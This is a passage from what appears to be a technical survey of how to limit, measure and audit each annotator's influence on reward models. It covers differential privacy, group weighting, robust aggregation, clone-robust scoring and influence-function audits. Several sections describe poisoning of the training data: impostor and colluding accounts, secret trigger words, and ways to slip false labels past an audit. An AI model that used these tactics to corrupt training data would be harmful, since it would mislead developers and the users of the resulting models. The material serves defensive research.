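sampling error ≈ √(q(1 − q)/n), privacy noise ≈ √2/(εn)

At ε = 1 and q = 0.5, the sampling error for a group of 1,000 is 0.016 and the privacy noise is 0.0014. For a group of ten, they are 0.16 and 0.14, so privacy adds almost as much error as the small sample does.

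Group size isn't the only factor. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, bound the error that privacy causes for a group by a quantity proportional to

1/(clipping factor × group's share of the data × feature-to-noise ratio)

The clipping factor measures how much of a group's gradient remains after clipping, and the feature-to-noise ratio compares the strength of the group's distinguishing features with the privacy noise. A small group with strong features may therefore lose little accuracy. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's test on wildlife photographs, the private model still recognised reptiles well, although the training data contained relatively few of them.

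Later studies have also found exceptions. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that privacy didn't always reduce accuracy more for the minority group on the standard Adult and Dutch datasets. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that privacy sometimes narrowed the accuracy gap between groups by lowering accuracy for all of them, which improves a fairness measure without helping any group. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026), a study of private image generators, found that privacy disproportionately harmed only some under-represented groups.

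Most of this evidence comes from classification, where examples of a rare class don't contradict the others. In preference data, a minority may label the same comparisons as everyone else and choose the opposite answer. The results therefore apply most directly to topics that few annotators compare. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's test on Reddit posts is closer to an annotator-level limit, because it clipped each participant's whole update and added noise to the total. The model trained this way mostly learned very common words, and predicted less accurately than the ordinary model for people who used between 500 and 1,000 different words.

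Qi, Wang and Wang's *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) is more closely related to reward models. They trained language models to predict answers to 94 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks about religion, politics and gender roles. Their main measure is the average error in predicting a population's combined answer, so it can't show whether privacy protection reduced accuracy more for some people than for others.

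Combining the answers also removes most of the disagreement before training begins. The version without privacy uses the median answer. One private version picks an answer with the exponential mechanism, scoring each answer by how many people gave it. If 70 of 100 people give one answer and 30 another, the odds at ε = 1 are e^20 to 1, or almost 500 million to 1, against the minority's answer. No published study appears to have directly tested whether private reward models serve some groups of annotators worse than others.

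### Protecting groups

One remedy is to combine preferences within each group first and then give every group a fixed weight in the final result. Suppose a group of 90 people and a group of ten each use a quadratically regularised median. If everyone in the group of ten reports −3, the group's score reaches −3 only if the limit L per person is at least 0.3. In the group of 90, a limit of 0.033 is enough, so the developer has to let each member of the smaller group move its score nine times as far. If ten impostors then join the smaller group and report the opposite, they bring its score back to zero, which cancels the minority's half of the final result if the two groups count equally.

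*A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact* (2023) recommends stratification, or running the private method separately on each group. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that separate models generally reduced unequal treatment, but that strong privacy protection hurt the smaller group because it had less data to offset the noise.

Developers can also sample people from small groups more often during training. In *What You See is What You Get* (2022), this narrowed the gaps between groups but lowered overall accuracy by about eight percentage points on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Sampling someone more often increases their influence, so developers have to recalculate the influence limit and the privacy guarantee.

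A max-min objective protects whichever group is worst off. The developer trains a reward model for each group and looks for the policy with the highest minimum score across groups. Suppose two real groups value response a at 0.8 and response b at 0.3. The objective picks a. A few accounts then form a third group and claim to value a at 0.1 and b at 0.3. The minimum score is now 0.1 for a and 0.3 for b, so the objective picks b no matter how many people are in the real groups. A single annotator can also defeat this objective by lying, as Kleine Buening and colleagues showed.

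Small groups cause problems for max-min objectives even when everyone is honest, because a reward model trained on little data is unreliable. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF performs significantly worse when groups supply unequal amounts of data. Its own method estimates traits that all groups share, so a small group benefits from everyone's data. However, false labels in one group can also affect the others. *APPA* keeps some weight on every group instead of concentrating entirely on the worst-off one, but a false group that keeps reporting dissatisfaction would still gain weight.

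Developers who don't know who belongs to which group can sort annotators or their comparisons into clusters and train a reward model for each. When Gopinadh and colleagues did this, overall accuracy rose from 47% to 68%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points, although the clusters only partly matched the real groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) objects that such methods rely on stable groups, while people's preferences change and their group membership may be unclear. If the clusters depend on labels, people can also enter one by imitating its members, or create a new one by giving the same unusual answers from many accounts.

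*PAFO* (2026) starts with known groups of annotators. It trains a shared reward model on everybody's data, and this model mostly learns the majority's preferences. It then trains a copy of the model further on each minority's data, so annotators in a minority have much more influence over their group's copy than over the shared model.

A system that knows which groups its users belong to can also give them different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that uses group membership, with a single comparison from each user. For every group, they bound how much its members prefer the best fixed mix of responses over the policy. The main term in this bound shrinks with the square root of the number of sampled members. A group that makes up 1% of 10,000 users has about 100 members, so its bound is about ten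 times as large as the bound for the whole population.

Another test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees. It divided the satisfaction that the best fixed mix would give a group by the satisfaction that the policy gave it, so a lower ratio is better. For the worst-served group, the ratio averaged 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with one that treated all users alike. Separate responses also limit some of the damage from false members, who mainly affect the group they join. But the guarantee assumes that the sampled users answer honestly.

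Choosing annotators to match the population avoids the need for special weights. Freedman proposes a jury of personal reward models that votes on responses, and finds that both the jury's membership and the voting rule could change the outcome substantially. A group that makes up 3% of the population would get three of 100 seats. If three genuine members volunteer and three impostors claim to belong to the group, drawing at random from those six would give the impostors half of the group's seats on average. Under majority rule, the other 97 jurors could also outvote the group's three.

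### Duplicated responses

Limiting each annotator's influence doesn't prevent distortions caused by the choice of responses to compare. Suppose people compare three descriptions of Paris, one about romance, one about art and one about food. Romance beats food 80% of the time and art 45% of the time, and art beats food 60% of the time. The average win rate is 62.5% for romance and 57.5% for art. If someone adds three near-copies of the art description, the averages become 52% for romance and 53% for art, so art now comes first even though nobody has changed their mind or gained more votes.

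Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a sufficiently close copy of a response barely changes any score. They prove that Bradley-Terry training with a penalty on large scores is not robust in this sense, because it ranks responses by average win rate. Their method weights each response by the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the dataset, so near-copies split one weight between them. In a test with descriptions of Paris and simulated annotators, adding copies changed the top-scoring topic from romance to art under standard training but hardly changed the scores under the weighted method.

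The method ignores who made each comparison, so someone who labels thousands of ordinary pairs keeps all of their influence. It also requires that the comparisons already represent the population's preferences. It therefore can't replace a limit on each annotator's influence, but a developer who lets users write prompts or responses may need both.

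## Auditing annotators with influence functions

Caps, clipping and robust aggregation limit every annotator's influence in advance. A developer can also train the reward model on all the comparisons first and then measure how much each annotator changed it. Retraining the model without each annotator's data in turn would measure this directly, but it would take 3,603 extra training runs for the five-country dataset. Influence functions estimate the result of each run from a single trained model. This audit covers only data that has already been submitted, so it gives no guarantee about what an annotator might submit next.

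### Scoring a comparison, then an annotator

Suppose the weights w minimise the average loss F(w) over M comparisons, and we give comparison k slightly more weight by adding ε · loss(w; d_k) to F. At the new minimum, the slope of the combined loss is zero:

∇F(w) + ε · g_k = 0

where g_k is the gradient of comparison k's loss. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how fast the weights move:

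dw/dε = −H⁻¹ g_k

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of F. Comparison k has weight 1/M, so deleting it changes the reward model's weights by about H⁻¹g_k/M.

To judge whether that movement is good or bad, the developer needs a validation set, a small collection of comparisons whose labels they trust. If v is the gradient of the total loss on this set, the influence of comparison k on the validation loss is

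I_k = −vᵀ H⁻¹ g_k

The example gradient g_k describes how the comparison pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the weights, which is small in directions that many other comparisons constrain and large in directions that few do. The validation gradient v converts that change into a change in loss on the trusted labels. A positive I_k means the comparison raises this validation loss, so it is harmful by the standard of the validation set.

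An annotator's score, A_i, is the sum of I_k over all of their comparisons. Deleting those comparisons changes the validation loss by about −A_i/M.

In the example with eleven annotators and one-bit labels, the pooled weight on flattery was 0.18. The Hessian at that weight is σ(0.18) · σ(−0.18), or 0.25. The eleventh annotator supplied 1/11 of the data, and their mean gradient is −0.45. The formula predicts that deleting their labels lowers the weight by 0.45/(11 × 0.25), or about 0.17. The true change is 0.18.

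### Finding biased labels in a reward model

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to reward models built on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. The main obstacle was the size of the Hessian. They used LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added weights, but that set still had 42 million weights, so the Hessian had almost two quadrillion entries.

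The exact influence formula averages many simple matrices, one per comparison, and inverts the result. Min and colleagues avoided that inversion by using DataInf, an earlier approximation that inverts each matrix first and then averages the inverses. DataInf needs only dot products between gradients, so they compressed each gradient in a way that roughly preserves dot products. They shuffled its entries, flipped signs at random and added up the entries within each of 65,536 groups. This shrank each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, compression took 11.1 hours and scoring another 92 seconds, while DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours. The compressed scores had a correlation of 0.93 or more with the originals.

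To test whether they could use the scores to find biased labels, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's early dataset and flipped some labels to favour the longer response. In another 15,000, they flipped labels to favour the more sycophantic response, as rated by two language models. The validation sets contained 2,629 comparisons in which the annotator preferred the shorter response and 171 in which the annotator preferred the less sycophantic one.

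| | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the researchers flipped | 6.56% | 4.17% |
| Detection AUC | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Unflipped labels flagged when the threshold catches 80% of flipped ones | 34% | 51% |
| Mislabelled among the 100 most harmful-scoring real comparisons | 47 | 55 |
| Mislabelled among 100 random real comparisons | 13 | 33 |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label gets a more harmful score than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best alternative score, based on the reward model's confidence in each label, reached 0.62 for length and 0.59 for sycophancy. At the same false positive rate, influence scores also identified more flipped labels than GPT-4o, by 5 percentage points for length and 15 for sycophancy.

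At an AUC of 0.8, a developer would still have to flag about 5,500 of the 15,000 comparisons to catch 80% of the labels flipped towards length, and only about one in seven of those comparisons would have a flipped label. Some of the others may have been mislabeled originally. The last two rows of the table use the original data, with no flipped labels. Four people, two of whom wrote the paper, judged these responses again without seeing the original choices. Even among the 100 comparisons scored most harmful in the length test, they agreed with the original label in 38 cases and called 15 a tie.

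#### The validation set decides what counts as harmful

About 50 trusted comparisons were enough for good detection, but the result depended on which comparisons were used. When Min and colleagues took the validation set from HelpSteer2, which has different kinds of prompts and responses, the AUC for detecting length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.620. It fell to 0.202 when annotators had preferred the longer response in the validation set. In that case, the method ranked the labels that had been flipped to favor longer responses as the most helpful in the dataset.

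Retraining had a similar effect. The researchers flipped the labels with the most harmful scores and trained the reward model again. With 9.84% of labels flipped, accuracy on the set that favours short responses rose from 50% to 64%, above the 59% from the original clean labels. Accuracy on the set that favours long responses fell from 45% to 38%. The correction went beyond repairing the damage and pushed the model towards the validation set's preference. These results are weak evidence, because even the model trained on clean labels was only about 49% accurate on the two sets combined, no better than guessing.

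In a second experiment, a simulated non-expert used the scores to adjust how much weight to give qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The non-expert's agreement with a simulated expert rose by 15.8 percentage points, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2.

#### From comparisons to people

Min and colleagues score individual comparisons but don't add up the scores for each annotator. Adding them up should average out much of the noise. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width and the AUC were 0.8, flipped labels would score about 1.2 standard deviations higher than the rest on average. An annotator who flipped half of 67 labels would then have a mean score about five standard errors above an honest annotator's. The real gap would probably be smaller, because one person's comparisons often resemble each other, and so do the errors in their scores.

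*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest test on real people. It used MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 examples in which crowdworkers wrote sentences that agreed with, contradicted or were neutral towards a given sentence. The researchers estimated each crowdworker's effect on a linear classifier by summing the influence of that person's examples, then measured actual effects by removing crowdworkers' data and retraining. The estimated and actual effects had rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of text.

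The number of examples a crowdworker wrote did not predict their influence on test performance. Crowdworkers who improved the model in some genres also tended to make it worse in others, so a single score per person can hide much of this variation.

### The smallest set of votes that changes the answer

A developer may care less about the average effect on a validation set than about one particular conclusion, such as which of two responses scores higher. The maximum influence perturbation is the largest change in a chosen quantity that someone can cause by dropping at most a share α of the data. Write gap(D) for the difference between two fitted scores on dataset D. The task is to find the set S that maximises

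gap(D) − gap(D without S), where S contains at most αN of the N comparisons

Trying every set of votes is impossible, since a dataset of 57,477 votes already contains over 1.6 billion pairs. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate each vote's influence on the gap, drop the votes with the largest effects in the desired direction, and refit the Bradley-Terry model exactly to check whether the order really changes. The whole process took less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

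They applied it to public rankings of language models, in which people compare two models' answers to the same prompt.

| Ranking, with human judges | Votes dropped to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

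The top two models in Chatbot Arena were both versions of GPT-4. One of them lost both decisive votes to much weaker models, and GPT-5.1 disagreed with the human judge both times. MT-bench was the most robust of these rankings, perhaps because it used expert judges and carefully designed questions.

Rankings look much more stable when votes are dropped at random. When Huang and colleagues dropped a random 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes, about 575 each time, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In the other rankings, the top model never changed. A developer who tests a model's stability by resampling the data would therefore probably miss its dependence on a few particular votes.

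The two-vote result depended more on how close the top models were than on how much power each vote had. After the researchers removed all the second-placed model's matches, changing the winner took 38 votes. After they also removed the matches of the third- to fifth-placed models, it took 63.

Reward models use the same Bradley-Terry loss, and many of the responses they compare are also close in quality. Small changes in the data may therefore reverse which response scores higher, although each comparison also informs the scores of responses with similar features, whereas a ranking scores each item separately. A developer could run the same search over people by summing each annotator's influence on the gap between two responses' scores, dropping the annotators with the largest sums and refitting the model. This would show how few annotators must be removed to change the preferred response.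 Nobody seems to have published such a test on a reward model.

### Why an audit is not a bound

Even for the comparisons an annotator did submit, an influence score is only an estimate.

The mean of the eleven reported weights shows where the error comes from. It minimises the sum of ½(w − θ_n)² over the annotators, and the Hessian of this sum is 11. At the mean of 0.91, the liar's gradient is 0.91 − 10 = −9.09, so the first-order estimate is that removing the liar lowers the mean by 9.09/11, or 0.83. The true decrease is 0.91. The estimate is too small because it divides by 11, the Hessian with the liar included, instead of 10, the Hessian for the remaining annotators.

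| Case | First-order estimate of the effect of removal | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ten honest annotators and one liar | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Ten honest annotators and two liars | 1.39 | 1.67 |
| Ten honest annotators and nine liars | 2.49 | 4.74 |
| One annotator who supplies all 100 labels on a topic | 0.79 | 3.36 |

The last row uses one-bit labels that all favour the same feature, with a penalty of ½w² added to their total loss. The fitted weight is 3.36, so the reward model predicts that people prefer the response with one more unit of the feature 97% of the time. Without this annotator it would predict 50%, because nobody else has labelled the topic, but the estimate is 93%.

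Koh and colleagues derive a correction for removing k identical comparisons. It divides the first-order estimate by

1 − k · s · dᵀH⁻¹d

where s = σ(w · d) · σ(−w · d) and H is now the Hessian of the total loss, including the penalty. In the last example, the annotator's labels supply 76% of the curvature that holds the weight in place, so the correction multiplies the estimate by 4.2 and gives the right answer. The error is therefore largest when few other comparisons bear on the same feature, which is also when an attacker needs the fewest labels.

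On real data, influence estimates are much better at ranking groups by the effect of removing them than at predicting the size of that effect. Koh and colleagues removed groups of 0.25% to 25% of the examples from five datasets. The estimated and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, though the estimates were usually too small. They also constructed artificial data on which an estimate had the wrong sign, so accurate ranking is not guaranteed on other data.

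#### Neural networks

All of these results are for linear models with convex losses. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found fairly accurate estimates in small image classifiers but frequent errors in very deep and wide ones. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traced most of the mismatch between the estimates and actual retraining to three causes. Retraining from scratch can reach a different solution than retraining from the finished model. The calculation adds a term to H to make it invertible, which also holds the weights near their current values. And developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so further training changes the weights even if no data are removed.

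Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate quite well how the trained model would change if we adjusted it to fit one example less closely while keeping its other predictions about the same. This estimate can help to find mislabelled comparisons, but it doesn't show what the reward model would have been like if an annotator had never taken part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying neural networks, likewise reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents Bae and colleagues' version as a remedy.

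Rare harmful examples are especially hard to find with influence functions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, mixed 20 harmful examples into the data for fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and used DataInf to trace the model's harmful answers back to them. The top-ranked example was harmful 92.5% of the time when half the data were harmful, but only 7.3% of the time when 8% were, about the same as picking at random. The simpler method of looking for training examples with similar internal representations succeeded 97.7% of the time. Min and colleagues had more success with DataInf at a similar share of bad labels, but they were looking for one tendency shared by hundreds of labels, which is easier than tracing single answers.

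### Annotators who know about the audit

*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that an adversary can systematically tamper with influence scores for logistic regression models, which include linear reward models. Attackers can also use influence estimates to choose which comparisons to poison.

An annotator can escape the audit more simply by labeling topics that the validation set leaves out. If no trusted comparison mentions the invented animal from Hillel and colleagues' experiment, the validation gradient has almost no component in the direction that the false labels push the model. Those labels then score close to zero, however far they moved the model. The same is true of a secret trigger word, since a developer who doesn't know the word can't include it in the validation set.

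A developer can partly close this gap by measuring how much worse the model would fit an annotator's labels if it were trained without them. Koh and colleagues call this the change in self-loss, and it needs no validation set. For the annotator who supplied all 100 labels on a topic, the average loss on those labels would rise from 0.03 to 0.69. An honest expert who is the only person labelling a specialist subject would get the same result, so a high value is a reason to ask someone else to label the topic.

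Annotators can also offset harmful labels with helpful ones. Someone with 640 comparisons could include 100 false ones about a single company's shares and still have a good total score. Scoring each annotator separately by topic would make this harder.

### Cheaper checks

Most companies check annotators' work without estimating influence at all. An expert can relabel some of an annotator's comparisons and count how often the two agree. Liu and colleagues calculate how much this reveals. If the annotator judges a share η of comparisons carefully and guesses the rest, the chance of agreement is

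(1 + c · η)/2

where c measures how strongly and consistently the annotator and the expert prefer the same responses. On close calls c is small. With c = 0.3, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 65% of the time and one who guesses on a fifth of comparisons agrees 62% of the time. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, distinguishing careful from careless annotators took between 100 and 500 inspected labels per person, even under optimistic assumptions. At that price, as they point out, a company could have the experts do the labelling themselves.

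Their alternative is to show annotators some comparisons twice. The chance that the two answers match is (1 + η(1 − δ))/2, where δ measures how often careful people change their minds. With δ = 0.1, the same two annotators would repeat their own answers 95% and 86% of the time, a much easier difference to detect. The check also doesn't penalise anyone for having unusual tastes.

Test questions with known answers are another option, but they work only where one response is clearly better. All these checks measure how carefully annotators work, so they miss an attentive annotator who always picks the more flattering response. Influence scores can detect such an annotator if the validation set contains honest judgements about flattery.

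The most direct way to check an annotator's influence is to retrain without their labels. This is practical for every annotator when the model being trained is a linear layer on fixed features. For a full neural network, it makes more sense to shortlist annotators by influence score and retrain only to check those people, as Huang and colleagues do with votes. Each check needs several runs with different random seeds, because two runs on the same data can give different scores. According to Liu and colleagues, a developer can learn little about one annotator from the finished language model's performance, because companies pool that person's labels with everyone else's and often with AI-generated data.

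Removing one person at a time can miss people who support each other's false labels. If two accounts had each supplied 50 labels on the topic in the last row of the table, removing one would lower the weight only from 3.36 to 2.82, while removing both would lower it to 0. Statisticians call this masking, and Huang and colleagues give it as a reason their search may miss some small sets of decisive votes. Testing every pair in the five-country dataset would take about 6.5 million retrainings.

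### Acting on a finding

The mildest response to an annotator's bad score is to have other people label the same comparisons. This separates mistakes from sincere disagreement better than the score does, and it adds evidence on topics where no one else's labels opposed the annotator's. A developer can also give the annotator's labels less weight or remove them, but must then retrain the reward model and any language model already trained with it.

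There is little evidence that removing data based on influence scores improves a reward model. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a reward model with about one billion parameters on roughly 8,500 comparisons of summaries. Removing the 10% of comparisons with the most harmful influence scores raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on a test set of 1,000.

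Companies can also tie pay to the results of their checks. Liu and colleagues compare two bonus schemes with an ideal in which the company knows exactly how careful each annotator is. With n checked labels, the company's shortfall from this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n if pay rises steadily with measured agreement, but more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), if annotators get an all-or-nothing bonus.

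Removing inconsistent annotators can change the values reflected in the data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined ratings of texts' harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average than the rest. Filtering out the less consistent half reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The paper leaves open whether this filtering would produce a better reward model.

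## How the methods compare, and what collusion does to each

Clipping, differential privacy, robust aggregation and audits all concern how much a reward model changes when one annotator's data change, but they measure the change differently and require different things from the developer. The last row of the table gives the weight on flattery in the eleven-annotator example, where the plain mean is 0.91.

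| | Capping and clipping | Differential privacy | Robust aggregation | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | How far one annotator can move the weights | How much one annotator can change the probability of any model | How far one annotator can move each score | Nothing; it estimates the effect of submitted data |
| Against whom | Any one account | Any one account | Any minority (median) or any one account (regularised median) | Annotators whose effect shows up on trusted comparisons |
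| Worst case or estimate | Worst case, but only for single steps in a neural network | Worst case, including neural networks | Worst case, including neural networks if the developer combines scores | Estimate |
| What the developer must know | Who made each comparison | Who made each comparison | The same, with enough labels per person to fit a personal model | The same, with a set of trusted comparisons |
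| Main cost | Strong dissent counts for less | Noise, which can swamp a small dataset | Errors in the personal models | Computing time and manual review |
| Weight on flattery | 0.09 | 0.09 on average, plus noise of average size 0.18 at ε = 1 | 0 | 0.91, or 0 once the developer removes the eleventh annotator |

Several theorems show when one of these guarantees implies another.

### From an influence limit to privacy

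If a rule limits each annotator's influence, adding noise is enough to make it private. In an appendix to *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah and colleagues add Laplace noise of scale L/ε to each score, where L is the most the score can change when one voter is discarded. This makes a published score ε-differentially private. With L = 0.1 and ε = 1, the noise has an average size of 0.1.

The theorem is stated for a whole list of scores, but the argument works only for one score at a time, because Laplace noise has to match the total change an annotator can cause across everything published. An annotator who can move 67 scores by 0.1 each can cause a total change of 6.7, so the noise on every score would have to average 6.7 in magnitude.

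A developer can avoid this by adding noise to the reward model's weights. Under the regularised geometric median, discarding one annotator moves the whole weight vector by at most L. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8L to each weight then gives ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−5). This guarantee covers every score the model later computes, provided the features didn't come from the same annotators' data. With L = 0.1 and a feature vector of length 1, the typical error in a score is about 0.48. A project with more annotators can choose a smaller L and add less noise.

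### From privacy to robustness

How well privacy protects against poisoning depends on how rarely the private method fails on honest data. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, let the developer define a set of acceptable results, such as models with a flattery weight below 0.5. Let β be the probability that training on the honest data gives an unacceptable result. If k annotators then replace their data, this probability is at most

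e^(kε) · (β + kδ)

The proof replaces one annotator's data at a time, like the proof of Ma and colleagues' bound on an attacker's average cost.

In the earlier example with eleven annotators, with reports clipped to between −1 and 1 and Laplace noise at ε = 1, the published weight exceeds 0.5 with probability 3.2% if the eleventh annotator honestly reports 0. If they report 10 instead, the probability rises to 5.3%, which is within the theorem's upper bound of 8.7%.

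The guarantee becomes much stronger with more annotators, because the noise shrinks. With 3,603 annotators and an honest mean of 0, β is about e^(−901). Almost 900 of them, about a quarter, could collude and still have less than a 1% chance of pushing the weight above 0.5. Georgiev and Hopkins point out that their theorem covers a constant share of bad data only if β shrinks exponentially with the size of the dataset, as it often does for the best private methods in statistics.

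A reward model trained with DP-SGD is unlikely to get such a guarantee. At ε = 1 and the usual δ of 10^(−5), the δ term alone pushes the bound above 100% once ten annotators collude. Even with δ = 0, tolerating 36 colluding annotators would require a β of about 2 × 10^(−18), which is too small to confirm with test runs. The developer also can't make failure rarer by training many times and keeping the best model, because each run uses more of the privacy budget.

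### From robustness to privacy

Robustness implies privacy only under further conditions. Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker (2021), in *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations*, explain why a robust method isn't automatically private. Privacy has to hold for every dataset, while robustness theorems usually assume that the honest data come from a well-behaved distribution. The median, for instance, is stable when reports cluster around one value, but a single vote can move it from 0 to 5 when annotators are evenly split between those two values.

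A private method must also hide the reports of ordinary annotators, not only those of outliers. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the eleventh report is, but it can expose the report in the middle. In the example, the median is 0 because two honest annotators report 0. If one of them reports 0.05 instead, the median becomes 0.05, and the developer publishes that person's exact report.

Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, describe a general way to make a robust rule private. For every possible result t, count the smallest number of annotators who would have to change their data for the rule to return t. Then draw the published result at random, giving t a probability proportional to

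e^(−count · ε/2)

Changing one person's data changes each count by at most 1, so the draw is ε-differentially private. If the rule is robust, results far from the honest one have high counts and are rarely drawn.

Eleven annotators are far too few for this method. Suppose the developer applies it to the median, with ε = 1 and possible weights from −10 to 10. Moving the median to 0.1 takes one changed report, and moving it to anything between 0.4 and 10 takes five. Each distant value is therefore unlikely, but there are so many that the published weight falls outside the honest range of −0.4 to 0.4 about 86% of the time. With a hundred times as many annotators in the same proportions, reaching a distant value would take about 500 changed reports, and the published weight would almost never be that far out.

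In general, the original rule has to tolerate a share of corrupted data of at least about

(d · log R + log(1/β))/(nε)

where d is the number of weights, R is the largest allowed length of the weight vector, n is the number of annotators and β is the chance of failure. Constants and smaller logarithms are left out. With R = 10, β = 0.01, ε = 1 and 3,603 annotators, the required share is 0.4% for five features and 49% for 768. The first is easy to achieve, but no rule of this kind can tolerate much more than the second. Asi and colleagues also prove that for a single number, the best possible private error is essentially the best possible error when about 1/ε contributors are corrupt. Privacy and robustness are then almost the same problem.

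Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, independently found nearly the same construction. Their basic version also needs a limit on the possible weights. Without one, it gives no useful result for rules such as the median, which offer no guarantee once half the data are corrupt. A second version removes the limit but guarantees only (ε, δ)-privacy. It also requires the original rule to be stable on every dataset the rule accepts, though the rule may reject datasets on which it would be unstable, such as an evenly split one.

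Counting how many annotators would have to change is usually too slow for large problems. Hopkins and colleagues found efficient versions for some tasks, including estimating the mean of data that follow a bell curve. But efficiency can reduce accuracy. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows this for estimating that mean privately. The error from privacy is roughly d/(εn) for the slow method, and the paper's fast method adds a term of about d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2) n^(3/4)). With ε = 1, d = 768 features and n = 100,000 annotators, the error is about 0.008 for the slow method and 0.034 for the fast one. The paper also gives evidence, based on a standard but unproven assumption about efficient algorithms, that no fast method can do much better.

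These theorems treat each annotator as one data point. They would apply to a reward model if each annotator contributed one fitted weight vector, but they don't apply directly to a network trained on pooled comparisons.

### From privacy to honest reporting

An annotator who can hardly change the outcome has little to gain from lying. McSherry and Talwar used this idea to design auctions in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*. Suppose an annotator's payoff from the final model lies between 0 and 1, and training is ε-differentially private with δ = 0. Changing that annotator's labels can then change the probability of any outcome, and therefore the annotator's average payoff, by at most a factor of e^ε. If honest labels give an average payoff of U, false ones give at most e^ε · U. Since U is at most 1, the gain from lying is at most e^ε − 1.

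Applying the same inequality in reverse gives a tighter limit of 1 − e^(−ε). At ε = 0.1, the two limits are 0.105 and 0.095. At ε = 1, they are 1.72 and 0.63, and the first rules out nothing. At ε = 8, the only setting at which AUP-RLHF improved the summaries, even the tighter limit is 0.9997.

When ε is small, the guarantee has two advantages over exact strategyproofness. Pai and Roth explain in *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) that it still holds when a developer combines several private procedures, with their ε values added up, while a combination of strategyproof rules may reward lying. It also covers groups, which strategyproofness does not in general.

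The payments described earlier can deter a single annotator from lying but fail when the same annotator controls two accounts. In the example with two annotators and two responses, annotator 1 could switch the choice to response b by lying, but had to pay 1/2 for a gain of 1/4. Suppose annotator 1 now opens a second account and tells the same lie from both. If one of the two accounts were removed, the other would still make response b win, so neither account changes the outcome by itself, neither pays anything, and annotator 1 keeps the whole gain.

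When privacy keeps any single report from changing the outcome much, every report is nearly as good for the annotator as the truth, so the annotator has almost no reason to lie but also almost no reason to read the responses. Pai and Roth credit this observation to Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*. Nissim and colleagues restore the incentive by occasionally using a second rule under which lying leaves the annotator worse off. The combined method is exactly strategyproof when each person's payoff depends only on their own preferences, and its loss in quality is proportional to one over the square root of the number of participants.

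An influence limit without added noise doesn't guarantee honesty in the same way. If the system always returns the highest-scoring response, a tiny change in a score can change which response it returns and completely change someone's payoff. KL-regularised policies avoid such jumps because they choose responses at random. If the penalty has strength η and replacing one annotator can change each score by at most 2L, no response's probability changes by more than a factor of e^(4L/η). With L = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the factor is e^0.4, and the gain from lying is at most 0.33. This limit on the gain applies to the annotator's average payoff over any number of prompts, whereas the privacy guarantee weakens with each published response.

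### When accounts work together

Suppose the eleventh annotator opens k accounts, and each one reports a flattery weight of 10. The ten honest reports stay the same.

| Accounts | Plain mean | Mean after clipping to between −1 and 1 | Median | Regularised median, L = 0.1 | Robustified mean, L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
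| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 6.67 | 0.67 | 10 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 9.09 | 0.91 | 10 | 9 | 4.55 |

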